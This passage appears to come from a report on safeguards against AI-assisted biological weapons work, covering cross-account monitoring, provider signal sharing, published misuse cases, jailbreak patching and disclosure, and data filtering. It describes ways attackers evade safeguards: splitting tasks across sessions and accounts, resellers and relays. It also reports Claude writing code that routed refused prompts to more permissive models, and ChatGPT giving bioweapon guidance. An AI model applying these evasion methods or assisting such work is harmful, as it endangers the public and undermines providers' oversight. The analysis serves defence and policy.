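If reading requests isn't enough, the provider needs evidence about who is sending them. Accounts may share a payment card, a phone number, a device or a network address. A provider can also ask for identity documents, which makes each additional account harder to open. Suppose an attacker needs 60 requests and sends no more than three from each account, which requires 20 accounts. Opening them all takes a little over three hours at ten minutes each, but 120 hours if getting past an identity check takes six hours per account.

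Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, whose biology benchmark tests monitors on one user at a time, think that switching accounts is a real burden for attackers. They argue that each new account may need a different payment method, that banks already have to verify their customers, and that the switching may itself look abnormal. Their experiments don't test these claims. There is some evidence that determined groups can manage the switching. According to Khilar, Anthropic reported in 2026 that people had tried to copy its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

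Identity checks can help even if they link only a few of a campaign's accounts, because the monitor can use those accounts to search for the rest. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts and searched for others whose requests moved in the same direction, the search recovered 96% to 100% of the whole group. The test made this easier by using ideal thresholds and assuming that the provider knew the campaign's size. Still, it suggests that combining identity evidence with request monitoring works better than using either alone.

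Linking accounts can group unrelated users together or miss people who are working together. A university may pay for 200 researchers with one card, and if the provider treats them as one person, their combined questions could look like a weapons project. Two conspirators may have separate cards and genuine passports, leaving the provider with no payment or identity record that connects them.

Identity checks pose a considerable privacy risk. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and an identity check attaches a legal name to all of it. A leak or a government demand would then expose far more than a list of email addresses. Sun, Zhao and colleagues note that strong identity checks also shut out some legitimate users, who lack accepted documents or won't hand them over. A provider could reduce the privacy risk by having another company check documents and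 pass on only a code unique to each person. The provider would then know that two accounts belong to the same person without knowing who that is, though it would need the other company's help to report anyone to the authorities.

Cross-account monitoring also reduces customers' privacy, even without identity checks. The provider must keep old requests and have a model review one customer's text when deciding whether to refuse another customer's request. The system would have to exclude customers with zero data retention.

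### Sharing signals between providers

An attacker can also spread a task across several providers. Suppose three providers each review a cluster once it contains five suspicious requests, and the attacker sends four to each. None of them starts a review, although together they have received twelve suspicious requests.

The main arrangement for sharing information between AI companies is a voluntary agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories: vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats, and capabilities of concern. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, threats can include information about the people behind an attack and technical signs of their activity. The update also reports that members have already shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

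Sharing a jailbreak helps other companies repair their safeguards, but it wouldn't reveal the attacker with twelve requests. For that, the companies would have to share something about their users, and the more useful the information is, the more it intrudes:

| What one provider shares | What another provider can do with it | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| A working jailbreak | Test and repair its own safeguards | Small, if no customer's text comes with it |
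| A description of a suspicious pattern of requests | Search its own traffic for the same pattern | Usually small, but an unusual project may identify a laboratory |
| Scrambled phone or card numbers from banned accounts | Find accounts that the same person has opened | Moderate, because someone can scramble every possible phone number and look for matches |
| The text of flagged conversations | Check whether its own users are asking for the missing parts | Large, because most flagged users are probably innocent |

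Sharing flags between companies can also spread mistakes. In the earlier invented example, two stages of monitoring left a list of 28 accounts, of which about 20 were legitimate. If the provider shared that list and others banned everyone on it, about 20 innocent people could lose access to every major model at once, perhaps without learning why. It would be safer for the receiving company to treat a shared flag as a reason to check its own records, and to delete the flag after a set time if it finds nothing.

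A Frontier Model Forum brief on information sharing (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share. It recommends learning from cybersecurity, where threat-intelligence sharing is more mature. Clear rules would matter most for the last two rows of the table. Without such rules, a company that shares customers' details may be breaking privacy law, while withholding them carries no obvious penalty.

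The Forum's reach is also limited. Its director, Meserole (2026), named six member companies in testimony that June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI or the Chinese developers. An attacker can also run an open-weight model on a private computer for some parts of a task, and no provider can log or share those requests.

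## What providers have detected in real use

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests, because AI companies rarely publish what their monitoring finds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, is an exception. It covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes the five cases of possible biological weapons work that Bettelheim and Owens mention. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. Anthropic withholds the names of the people, institutions and countries involved. It describes the people as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm.

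### Five research projects

| Project | What raised concern | What the classifiers did | Claude models | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter a virus | A plan to do the work at a military institute | Blocked every exchange about the application | Not stated | Bans, and reports to other AI companies and governments |
| Bird flu research | Possible pandemic risk and disguised access | Kept the work off stronger models | Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 | Ban |
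| Grant application on poxviruses | A state-linked laboratory and access through a reseller | Let it through | Opus 5 | Ban |
| Catalogue and design of venom molecules | Links to export-controlled toxins and a state-supported programme | Let it through by design | Not stated | Ban in May 2026, for evading location rules |
| Redesign of toxins | Instructions to keep progress reports vague | Let it through by design | Not stated | Ban in May 2026, for evading location rules |

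In the first case, investigating the blocked request was more useful than blocking it. Anthropic investigated because the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they intended to work at a military research institute. It traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to language models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The case supports flagging a conversation even after the model has refused, although Pramod and colleagues' benchmark counts such a flag as an error.

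Anthropic may also have been lucky. It writes that the request would normally have gone through the platform, which used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content of its traffic. In that case, investigators would have had much less to read.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only Anthropic's weakest class of models because the classifiers on stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and counts the case as a success for its safeguards. That seems fair, but the protection depends on the least protected models staying weak. The researcher started using Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. As providers retire old models, the weakest one available becomes more capable, so its safeguards have to improve too.

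The poxvirus application took about an hour, and Opus 5 drafted all of it, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone trying to strengthen one.

The classifier let the venom and toxin projects through largely unimpeded because Anthropic built it to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential. These scientists were designing new compounds that don't spread from person to person and could become either medicines or poisons. The classifier could score perfectly in a red-team exercise about known weapons and still let both projects through. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken that rule. Anthropic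 concludes that classifiers can't be the only safeguard for such research, and wants to offer the strongest biological capabilities through trusted access.

### Resellers and returning users

In the first case, Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, which forward requests to hide where they come from. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was developing its platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the platform's customers were still reaching Claude through companies that offered zero data retention.

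This complicates Clymer and colleagues' proposal to count the time needed to open a new account towards the effort of an attack. The operator lost a few days, but its customers may have lost no time because someone else handled the accounts.

The operator also changed the platform to send biology prompts to other companies' more permissive models. Its software test failed if a prompt that Claude normally rejects reached Claude. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote much of this code because the operator presented it as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Such a change would reduce the number of harmful requests Anthropic receives, so a fall in blocked requests can mean either that misuse has declined or that an intermediary has become better at sending it elsewhere. Despite the classifiers, Claude also contributed to the project after the bans by helping to edit outputs from the same line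 of research as the blocked application.

The poxvirus application came through another reseller. One account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Monitoring is usually based on the assumption that an account belongs to one person, but several people use a reseller's account. If one customer sends 50 messages about a dangerous project and the account carries 20,000, those messages make up only 0.25% of the account's history. Banning the account cuts off all the customers, but the one with the dangerous project can buy access from another reseller.

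Resellers do leave other traces. Anthropic linked this account's logins to proxies used by a group of accounts it had already banned, and that evidence didn't depend on what the customers asked. But large operations plan for bans. In a case about copying Claude's abilities, Anthropic reports that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in one pool and quickly moved their traffic to a second when Anthropic banned the first.

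### Work split across sessions

The same report contains real examples of the decomposition attacks that researchers had studied in tests. In one, an Iranian user with free accounts in 16 single-user organisations built malware and a phishing site aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards "performed less consistently", in Anthropic's words, when the user broke the work into smaller tasks and spread them over later sessions.

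Anthropic gives no success rate for the fragmented work, so the size of the drop is unknown. A refusal rate wouldn't be very informative, because many of the fragments were ordinary web development that Claude should help with. The share of the finished malware that came from Claude would be more useful.

In another case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, splitting the work so that no single session revealed its purpose. The safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that run without Claude, so the ban stopped further help but left the group with those tools.

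None of the five biology cases, as Anthropic describes them, clearly involves a scientist splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests. Biologists may rarely do this, or Anthropic's monitors may rarely catch it, since a successful attack would look like ordinary biology.

### How outside experts read the cases

Two biosecurity experts who reviewed the report before its release draw more alarming conclusions from it than Anthropic does. Andrew Weber, who oversaw American nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, sees "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thinks the cases support the concern that bad actors are covertly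 using AI to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens.

"What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised", Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz. He still finds it concerning that a military institution would do this work at all.

Klein's reading fits the published evidence better. Several scientists disguised their locations, but anyone in an unsupported country has to do that to use Claude, even for help with a cancer paper. The vague progress reports and the military institute are more suspicious, though a defensive programme might also be secretive. Asking the scientists might not settle the matter either. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

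Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science", and some with notable dual-use potential. Two press reports overstate this finding. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes all of these efforts as involving potentially concerning activity. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, presents a possibility as fact. Thirty-five is better understood as the number of projects Anthropic had to look at. The number that deserved serious worry is smaller and unpublished.

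Other specialists doubt that chatbots alone make biological weapons easy to produce. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai quoted by Ynetnews in April, compared viruses to complex machines. The difficulty of laboratory work is a strong reason to doubt that novices could succeed, but Anthropic's cases involve professionals, some of whom appear to have had suitable laboratories already. For them, the question is how much time Claude saved or how much skill it added, and Anthropic estimates this only for the bird flu researcher. An experienced virologist could presumably have written the poxvirus application without Claude, but more slowly.

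### How much went unseen, and for how long

Anthropic says its five cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found, rather than typical misuse. It doesn't say how many people attempted something similar, how many of them the classifiers stopped, or how many it thinks it missed. The cases therefore show that this kind of use happens and some of the ways safeguards fail, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from them.

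A provider could estimate how many misuse projects it misses by planting test accounts. Suppose red-teamers secretly run 20 realistic projects on the live service and the next sweep finds 12 of them, or 60%. If the same sweep finds 35 real projects, the true number is probably around 58 (35 / 0.6), so about 23 went undetected. The estimate would be too low if real users hide better than the red-teamers do, but it would still be better than no estimate.

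It is also hard to tell from the published dates how long detection took. The bird flu work lasted several weeks, and the toxin researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude, which suggests that the project ran for months. In the poxvirus case, Anthropic must have acted within about six weeks, because Opus 5 came out in late July 2026 and Anthropic's report covers activity up to August. But the application took only an hour to write, so even detection the next day would have been too late to affect it. In the first case, the classifier blocked the request immediately, but Anthropic doesn't say how long the platform had been running by then.

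For each case, a provider could publish the dates of the first relevant request, the first flag, the first human review and the ban. Outsiders could then see whether detection is getting faster, and the dates wouldn't identify a laboratory or help anyone get past a safeguard.

### What people asked ChatGPT

The Wall Street Journal's July 2026 investigation describes a less specialised group of users. It reported that since the summer of 2025, hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons. According to The Decoder's summary, some of them received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Other outlets made this sound worse, including DonanımHaber, whose Turkish headline, *ChatGPT, yüzlerce kullanıcıya biyolojik silah tarifi verdi*, translates as "ChatGPT gave hundreds of users a recipe for biological weapons".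 The number who got a usable answer is not public.

The Journal also reported on how OpenAI responded to these failures. OpenAI had rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it might help people with limited education create biological hazards. The Decoder reports that the company lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers after the release. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. The downgrade looks bad given the employees' findings, but OpenAI may have based it on other evidence that the press accounts don't mention.

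Glavcom's *ChatGPT видавав інструкції зі створення біозброї сотням користувачів*, a Ukrainian account of the investigation, reports that OpenAI says most of the requests concerned poisons. This limits the scale of the risk, because a poisoner can kill a family but can't start a pandemic. A company spokesperson said that safety measures have grown "significantly stronger", that OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and that it evaluates every model before release. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* reports the statement without figures, so readers can't tell how many of the same requests would succeed today.

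These users' intentions are even less clear than those in Anthropic's cases. A Russian-language summary, *ChatGPT и создание биологического оружия*, says that the requests were real attempts to get harmful information, not internal tests. Mediafax's *ChatGPT a oferit instrucțiuni despre crearea armelor biologice* reports that insiders couldn't tell whether similar questions put to Claude, Gemini and Grok came from people making weapons or people testing the chatbots. Both accounts can be right, because a user who isn't a company tester may be a curious teenager rather than a terrorist.

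### When to tell the police

OpenAI banned the users but did not report them to American law enforcement, and no federal law required it to. One of them had asked how to make a toxin and, according to Mediafax, also mentioned killing their parents. OpenAI says it can pass a user's details to the authorities when the danger is real. According to Glavcom, it had said earlier that staff review threats to harm others and may contact the police.

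Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring detected an account with possible links to violence, and the company banned it without telling the police. Eight months later, Canadian police alleged that the account's owner had killed eight people. A ban only removes access to the chatbot, so detecting an account early does not by itself prevent violence. Judging OpenAI's decision fairly would require knowing how many similar accounts it flagged whose owners never hurt anyone, and whether the police could have acted on a report.

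Reporting every flagged user to the police would also do harm, because most are probably innocent. It would expose many innocent people to investigation, and scientists who heard about it might stop asking ordinary questions. A sensible rule would give the subject of a question less weight than signs that are rare among honest users, such as a stated wish to hurt someone or an attempt to buy materials for a weapon. Under such a rule, the remark about killing parents should at least have led to an urgent human review.

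Reporting a case like Anthropic's first to the local police would be a mistake, because the scientists may be working for their own government. Anthropic shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. In a separate case, a tip from OpenAI about a returning user helped Anthropic find a Kenyan propaganda operation.

A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 would require developers of advanced models to tell the Commerce Department within seven days about safety incidents involving biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats, according to DonanımHaber. Seven days is too slow when someone may be about to poison another person, so companies would still need a direct route to the police. But the reports could give the department a count of incidents across companies, which no outsider has now. The usefulness of that count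 would depend on whether "incident" includes attempts that the safeguards blocked.

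## How a newly found jailbreak is patched

Banning an account stops one user for a while, but a jailbreak which that user found keeps working for everyone else until the provider changes the system. A complete repair has about nine steps:

| Step | What the provider does | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Report or detection | Learns that the jailbreak exists | Nobody reports it, or the report reaches the wrong team |
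| Reproduction | Gets the jailbreak to work on its own copy of the system | Missing details, and answers that vary from one try to the next |
| Severity rating | Judges how much dangerous help the jailbreak unlocks | A biologist has to read the answers |
| Interim measure | Suspends accounts or blocks the wording used | The block may also catch honest users |
| Variants | Has a language model write similar attacks | Mostly computing time |
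| Retraining | Trains a classifier or the main model on the attacks | Computing time, and more testing if the main model changes |
| Test for false blocks | Runs harmless requests through the updated system | The set needs legitimate questions that look suspicious |
| Rollout | Installs the update in every product and on every cloud platform | Other companies' schedules |
| Retest | Attacks the updated system again | Old attacks alone are not enough |

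The steps can overlap. A provider can suspend accounts before it finishes rating the jailbreak, and it can generate variants while the biologist is still reading.

### Reproducing, blocking and retesting

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a screenshot of one bad answer doesn't show how often a jailbreak works. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, recommends that a report identify the system, give timestamps, explain how to reproduce the flaw and name the policy it violates. If the flaw is in a model's output, the report should also include how often the bad output occurs across relevant prompts. This helps the provider decide what to fix first.

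The same randomness makes a retest easy to misread. Suppose a repair cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 90% to 5%. If the provider then tries the jailbreak ten times, it has about a 60% chance of failing every time (0.95¹⁰), and the provider may conclude that the repair blocks it completely. The jailbreak would have to fail 59 times in a row for the provider to be 95% confident that its true success rate is below 5%. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) likewise argues that one clean retest proves little, and that providers should specify the failure probability they will accept.

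Suspending an account or blocking a particular wording can be quick, but the attacker can open another account or reword the request. A lasting repair usually requires retraining either a classifier or the main model. The classifier is easier to retrain because it is separate from the main model. Retraining the main model can change its answers on any subject, so the provider has more to check afterwards.

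Majumdar and Chavan want every update to handle every item on two growing lists correctly, one of attacks the system must block and one of harmless requests it must let through. For biology, the harmless list should include hard cases, such as the vaccine researcher's question about influenza, as well as questions about homework and recipes.

The time a patch takes to roll out is easy to overlook. If a provider patches its own app after one day but the patch takes 12 days to reach a cloud platform that sells the same model, an attacker can keep using the jailbreak on that platform for those 12 days.

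### Turning one attack into a thousand examples

The idea behind the middle steps comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). They noticed that attackers often publicly broke even the best new defences within hours of release. So they asked how well a provider could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, instead of looking for a defence that never fails.

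Their method depends on what they call jailbreak proliferation. A language model reads an observed jailbreak, summarises its strategy, and writes a new one in the same style with a different harmful aim. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 of these variants for each of six known attack strategies. They then gave the variants, along with harmless requests, to five kinds of defence:

| Defence | How it uses the variants | How it did |
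|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Trains the model that screens requests | Best on both the same and altered attacks, with the smallest rise in refusals |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks | Cut the same attacks more than 15-fold, but did much worse on altered ones |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the requests | Also lost much of its effect on altered attacks |
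| Worked examples | Shows the screening model the five most similar known attacks | Lost less on altered attacks than text patterns or embeddings did |
| Added instructions | Appends text to each request to neutralise the attack | Sometimes did better on altered attacks, but gained little from more variants |

Given one observed example of each strategy, the retrained classifier reduced the success rate of the same attacks by 99.6% and of altered attacks by 93.6%, on average across three models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o. Much of this reduction came from the variants. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, the two kinds of attack together still succeeded 12% of the time. With 1,000 variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%.

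If an attack worked on half of all attempts before the update, a 99.6% reduction would leave it working about once in 500 attempts, while a 93.6% reduction would leave an altered version working about once in 31. Someone who can try the altered version 31 times without losing their account therefore has a good chance of getting through, so the update works much better if the provider also detects repeated failures. Text patterns would be a reasonable interim measure because they need only a single example, but the provider should expect attackers to get around them soon.

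All five defences refused more harmless requests than the original system. Peng and colleagues call the increase acceptable, and minimal for the retrained classifier. But they measured it on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from which its creators had filtered inappropriate content. The classifier's harmless training examples came from the same collection, which they acknowledge probably explains part of the good result. A virologist's questions are much closer to the attacks than a typical WildChat request is, so the retrained classifier might refuse virologists far more often.

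The attacks covered many kinds of harmful request and did not focus on biology. Peng and colleagues prepared the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the repaired system and adapt. They assume that the provider can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, which isn't true of a decomposition attack in which every answer looks harmless. They warn that rapid response may be inadequate on its own where a single answer can cause great harm. Rapid response suits biology only if OpenAI is right that an attacker would need help over many exchanges.

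Meng and Zhang's 2025 biosecurity agent uses a similar loop. The cross-account monitor built by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues could supply such a loop with examples of new jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours. None of this work measures how long a real provider takes to patch a real jailbreak.

### How well repairs held in a game

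*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied thousands of repairs that people made under attack, although the setting was a game. In Tensor Trust, released in 2023, each player protects a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model and tries to get other players' models to grant access. The attacks are prompt injections, text that leads a model to ignore its instructions. Players can read every attack on their own account and see whether it worked.

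Chen and colleagues followed 12,531 breaches, counting only the first time a family of similar attacks took over a given account. Many of the accounts were rarely used, and the owner came back within a week in only 27% of cases. Of the owners who came back, 32% had changed their defence within an hour of the breach, 62% within a day and 78% within a week. When owners changed their defence within a week, the median delay was 2.9 hours.

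| Later attacks | Success before the change | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Similar attacks on the repaired account | 52% | 22% |
| The exact text that caused the breach, on the repaired account | 86% | 36% |
| Similar attacks on other players in the same periods | 25% | 26% |

After breaches that led to no change, similar attacks succeeded 55% of the time. The rate against other players held steady, which suggests that the attacks had not stopped working everywhere. The before and after columns draw on different breaches, which could distort the comparison, but in the 218 breaches with attacks both before and after the change, the rate fell by a similar amount, from 54% to 24%. In a stricter comparison with other defenders, the repaired accounts improved by 24.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 36. Players chose whether and when to make changes,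 so some of the improvement may reflect which players made them.

Players had the full text of the attack that beat them. Changing their defence helped, but the same text still worked more than a third of the time. A provider could likewise be wrong to count a jailbreak as fixed on the day it installs an update.

The 2.9 hours is a poor forecast of how quickly a provider can patch a jailbreak. A player learns of a breach as soon as they open the attack history, while a provider may not know about a jailbreak for weeks. Players usually made repairs by rewriting a few sentences of instructions, and had no classifier to train or cloud platform to update. The game rejected a new defence if it blocked someone who entered the right code, but that is only one legitimate request, and a provider has to keep millions of different ones working. The game also used models from 2023, and the stakes were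 virtual money. Still, a provider's repairs might hold better than an amateur's, because it has specialists and can protect every customer with one update.

Chen and colleagues mainly studied what else players did with the attacks they received. When an attack beat a player, the player used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for similar attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached that player. Players reused only 1.0% of the attacks that nearly worked. Nearly all the reuse came from people who were already attacking others, so receiving an attack rarely led a player to start attacking. Still, 23.2% of the successful takeovers that Chen and colleagues analysed used a text that the attacker had received before first using it.

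Chen and colleagues suggest that anyone circulating a jailbreak report describe the technique without including the jailbreak's full text, or release the text only after the repair. They note that withholding it could also slow the repair. A provider's own engineers need the full text, unlike a customer who only needs to know that an update is urgent.

### Why the last repairs take longest

Majumdar and Chavan's model shows why it matters whether a repair covers one attack or a whole family. Suppose a system has N weaknesses, and each round of testing hits one of them at random, including ones the provider has already repaired. When k weaknesses remain, the chance of hitting one of those is k/N, so the expected wait is N/k rounds. Adding up the waits as k falls from N to 1 gives

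expected rounds = N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

Finding and repairing all 100 weaknesses takes about 519 rounds. The red team finds something new in only 100 of them, and in the rest it finds weaknesses that the provider has already repaired. The first 90 repairs take about 226 rounds and the last ten take about 293. A red team that keeps finding old problems may therefore conclude that the system is nearly safe when most of the rounds are still to come.

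If the 100 weaknesses fall into ten separate groups of ten, and a patch for any one weakness fixes its whole group, the same formula with N = 10 gives about 29 rounds, nearly 18 times faster. Even if each patch fixes its group only half the time and otherwise achieves nothing, the expected number of rounds is about 59. This is the best argument for generating variants before retraining, because the variants are meant to help repair the whole group instead of the single example.

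The calculation generously assumes that testing always has some chance of finding each remaining weakness, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. The game shows that repairs can fail badly. Some weaknesses are also harder to find than others. If each round of testing has only a one in 1,000 chance of finding a particular group of weaknesses, finding that group will take about 1,000 rounds on average, however quickly the provider repairs the others.

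New features, such as longer conversations and new tools, also make new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan prove that if the list of possible attacks grows without limit, a provider can eventually patch each attack and still always have at least one unpatched. A provider therefore has to keep looking for attacks even if it patches every one it finds.

They also compare spending on discovery with spending on repair. In their model an attacker and the provider race to find the same weakness:

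chance that the attacker wins = attacker's rate / (attacker's rate + provider's rate)

If an attacker would take 30 days on average to find a weakness and the provider would take ten, the attacker finds it first a quarter of the time. If repair then takes eight days on average, the expected exposure is two days per weakness (0.25 × 8). Halving the repair time reduces this to one day, and doubling the provider's rate of discovery reduces it to about 1.1 days. The two improvements reduce exposure by about the same amount here, but only faster discovery reduces the number of jailbreaks that attackers get to use. Attackers may also respond to faster repair by searching less, since a short-lived jailbreak is worth less to them. The model measures harm by how long a weakness stays open, so it fits a long biology project better than a case where the attacker needs only one answer.

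### Who can report a jailbreak

Many repairs can't start until an outsider reports the jailbreak to the provider, and often there is no obvious way to do so. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

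The largest developers are not much easier to reach, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. In August 2026 they described these routes for someone who has found a biological jailbreak:

| Developer | Route | Main drawback |
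|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private bounty programme | Applicants need approval, and a non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic | Private bounty programme | Participants need consent to disclose even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product | No way to describe the method, and no guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | Only an automated reply to a serious report |
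| Meta | Excludes jailbreaks from any vulnerability programme | No dedicated route |

Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak for Fable 5 without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference comes from outside pressure, because the US government had intervened over that model's cyber capabilities. There are better reasons to be careful with biology, because people can't be protected from a pathogen the way software can be patched against a published cyberattack. That justifies keeping the jailbreak itself secret, but it doesn't explain why a participant may not reveal that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic has since fixed it.

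The agreements can also delay fixes at other companies. A universal jailbreak may work on several providers' models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether someone who has reported it to one provider may tell the others. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement covers only its members, which do not appear to include SpaceXAI.

Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers before release. In its experience, developers listen to its findings but dispute how severe they are and set their own timetable for repairs. Developers rate the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and a high severity rating embarrasses them. Anthropic has published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar published scales for other dangerous subjects.

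Google defends its approach by saying that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, as Peng and colleagues did. The repair count suggests that working through every family of jailbreaks takes a long time, but that doesn't justify leaving a known family open, since a provider can probably block one reported family quickly.

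AISI and the NCSC, the British government's cyber security agency, have been less critical of the private programmes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that both thought OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties could be useful, just as vulnerability disclosure makes ordinary software more secure.

### The missing repair times

Providers publish very little about how long repairs take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that neither policymakers nor the public can see how quickly vendors respond. In the dated case they describe in most detail, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Their article appeared ten months later. xAI may have fixed the jailbreak without telling him, but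 without a repair date, nobody outside the company can calculate its response time.

Most public figures describe the attacks. Anthropic's bounty results, for example, show that red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in its production classifiers in roughly 1,700 hours of attacks. To measure how quickly the vulnerability was patched, outsiders would also need to know when Anthropic received the report, when an interim block took effect, and when the update reached the last product.

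Providers may have legal reasons for not acknowledging jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that someone could later use a company's record of a risk to sue it for negligence. If so, ignoring a report is legally safer for the company than acknowledging it and fixing the jailbreak slowly. A legal duty to acknowledge reports would remove that advantage.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected company at once, and allow a limited time for repairs before anything became public. It would also publish how long fixes took for each model. Ordinary software has had something similar since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began accepting vulnerability reports and coordinating repairs between companies. In July 2026, researchers from several American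 universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though companies can still choose not to respond. A clearinghouse's collection of working jailbreaks would also attract thieves, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that stolen jailbreaks would soon be used.

### Models that nobody can patch

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The developer can release a safer version later, but nobody can recall the copies people already have (University of Oxford, 2025). Users can also switch off any classifier that came with the model and retrain the model until it stops refusing. The developer therefore has to put any lasting protection into the model before release.

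Developers can filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the University of Oxford, EleutherAI and AISI, tested this on language models by removing text about dual-use biology. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and their general abilities were unaffected. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training designed to restore the missing knowledge. Earlier attempts to make models resist retraining had typically failed within several hundred steps.

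The results for biological models are less encouraging. These models learn from protein or genetic sequences instead of text, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of the ESM-2 family of protein models. The filtered models were clearly worse at several tasks involving viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect humans, but about as good on other proteins. Strict filtering also became more effective as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

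But further training on the missing kind of data restored the lost performance, using only about $80 of computing time even for the largest models. The cost rises with model size, but it would have to be vastly higher to stop a laboratory or a government. In October 2026, AISI also described data filtering for open-weight protein models as effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against this kind of retraining.

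The two sets of results can both be right. A language model that has never read about a subject lacks a large and varied body of knowledge, and restoring it requires finding suitable text, whereas a protein model lacks a particular kind of sequence, and much of that data is public. The $80 figure also excludes the skill needed to obtain the right data and retrain the model properly. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* raises the concern that language models can now supply some of that skill, and concludes that filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse biological models but does not block them. Restoring a model's performance on viral proteins is still a long way from making a weapon, because the user would have to turn the model's predictions into laboratory work.

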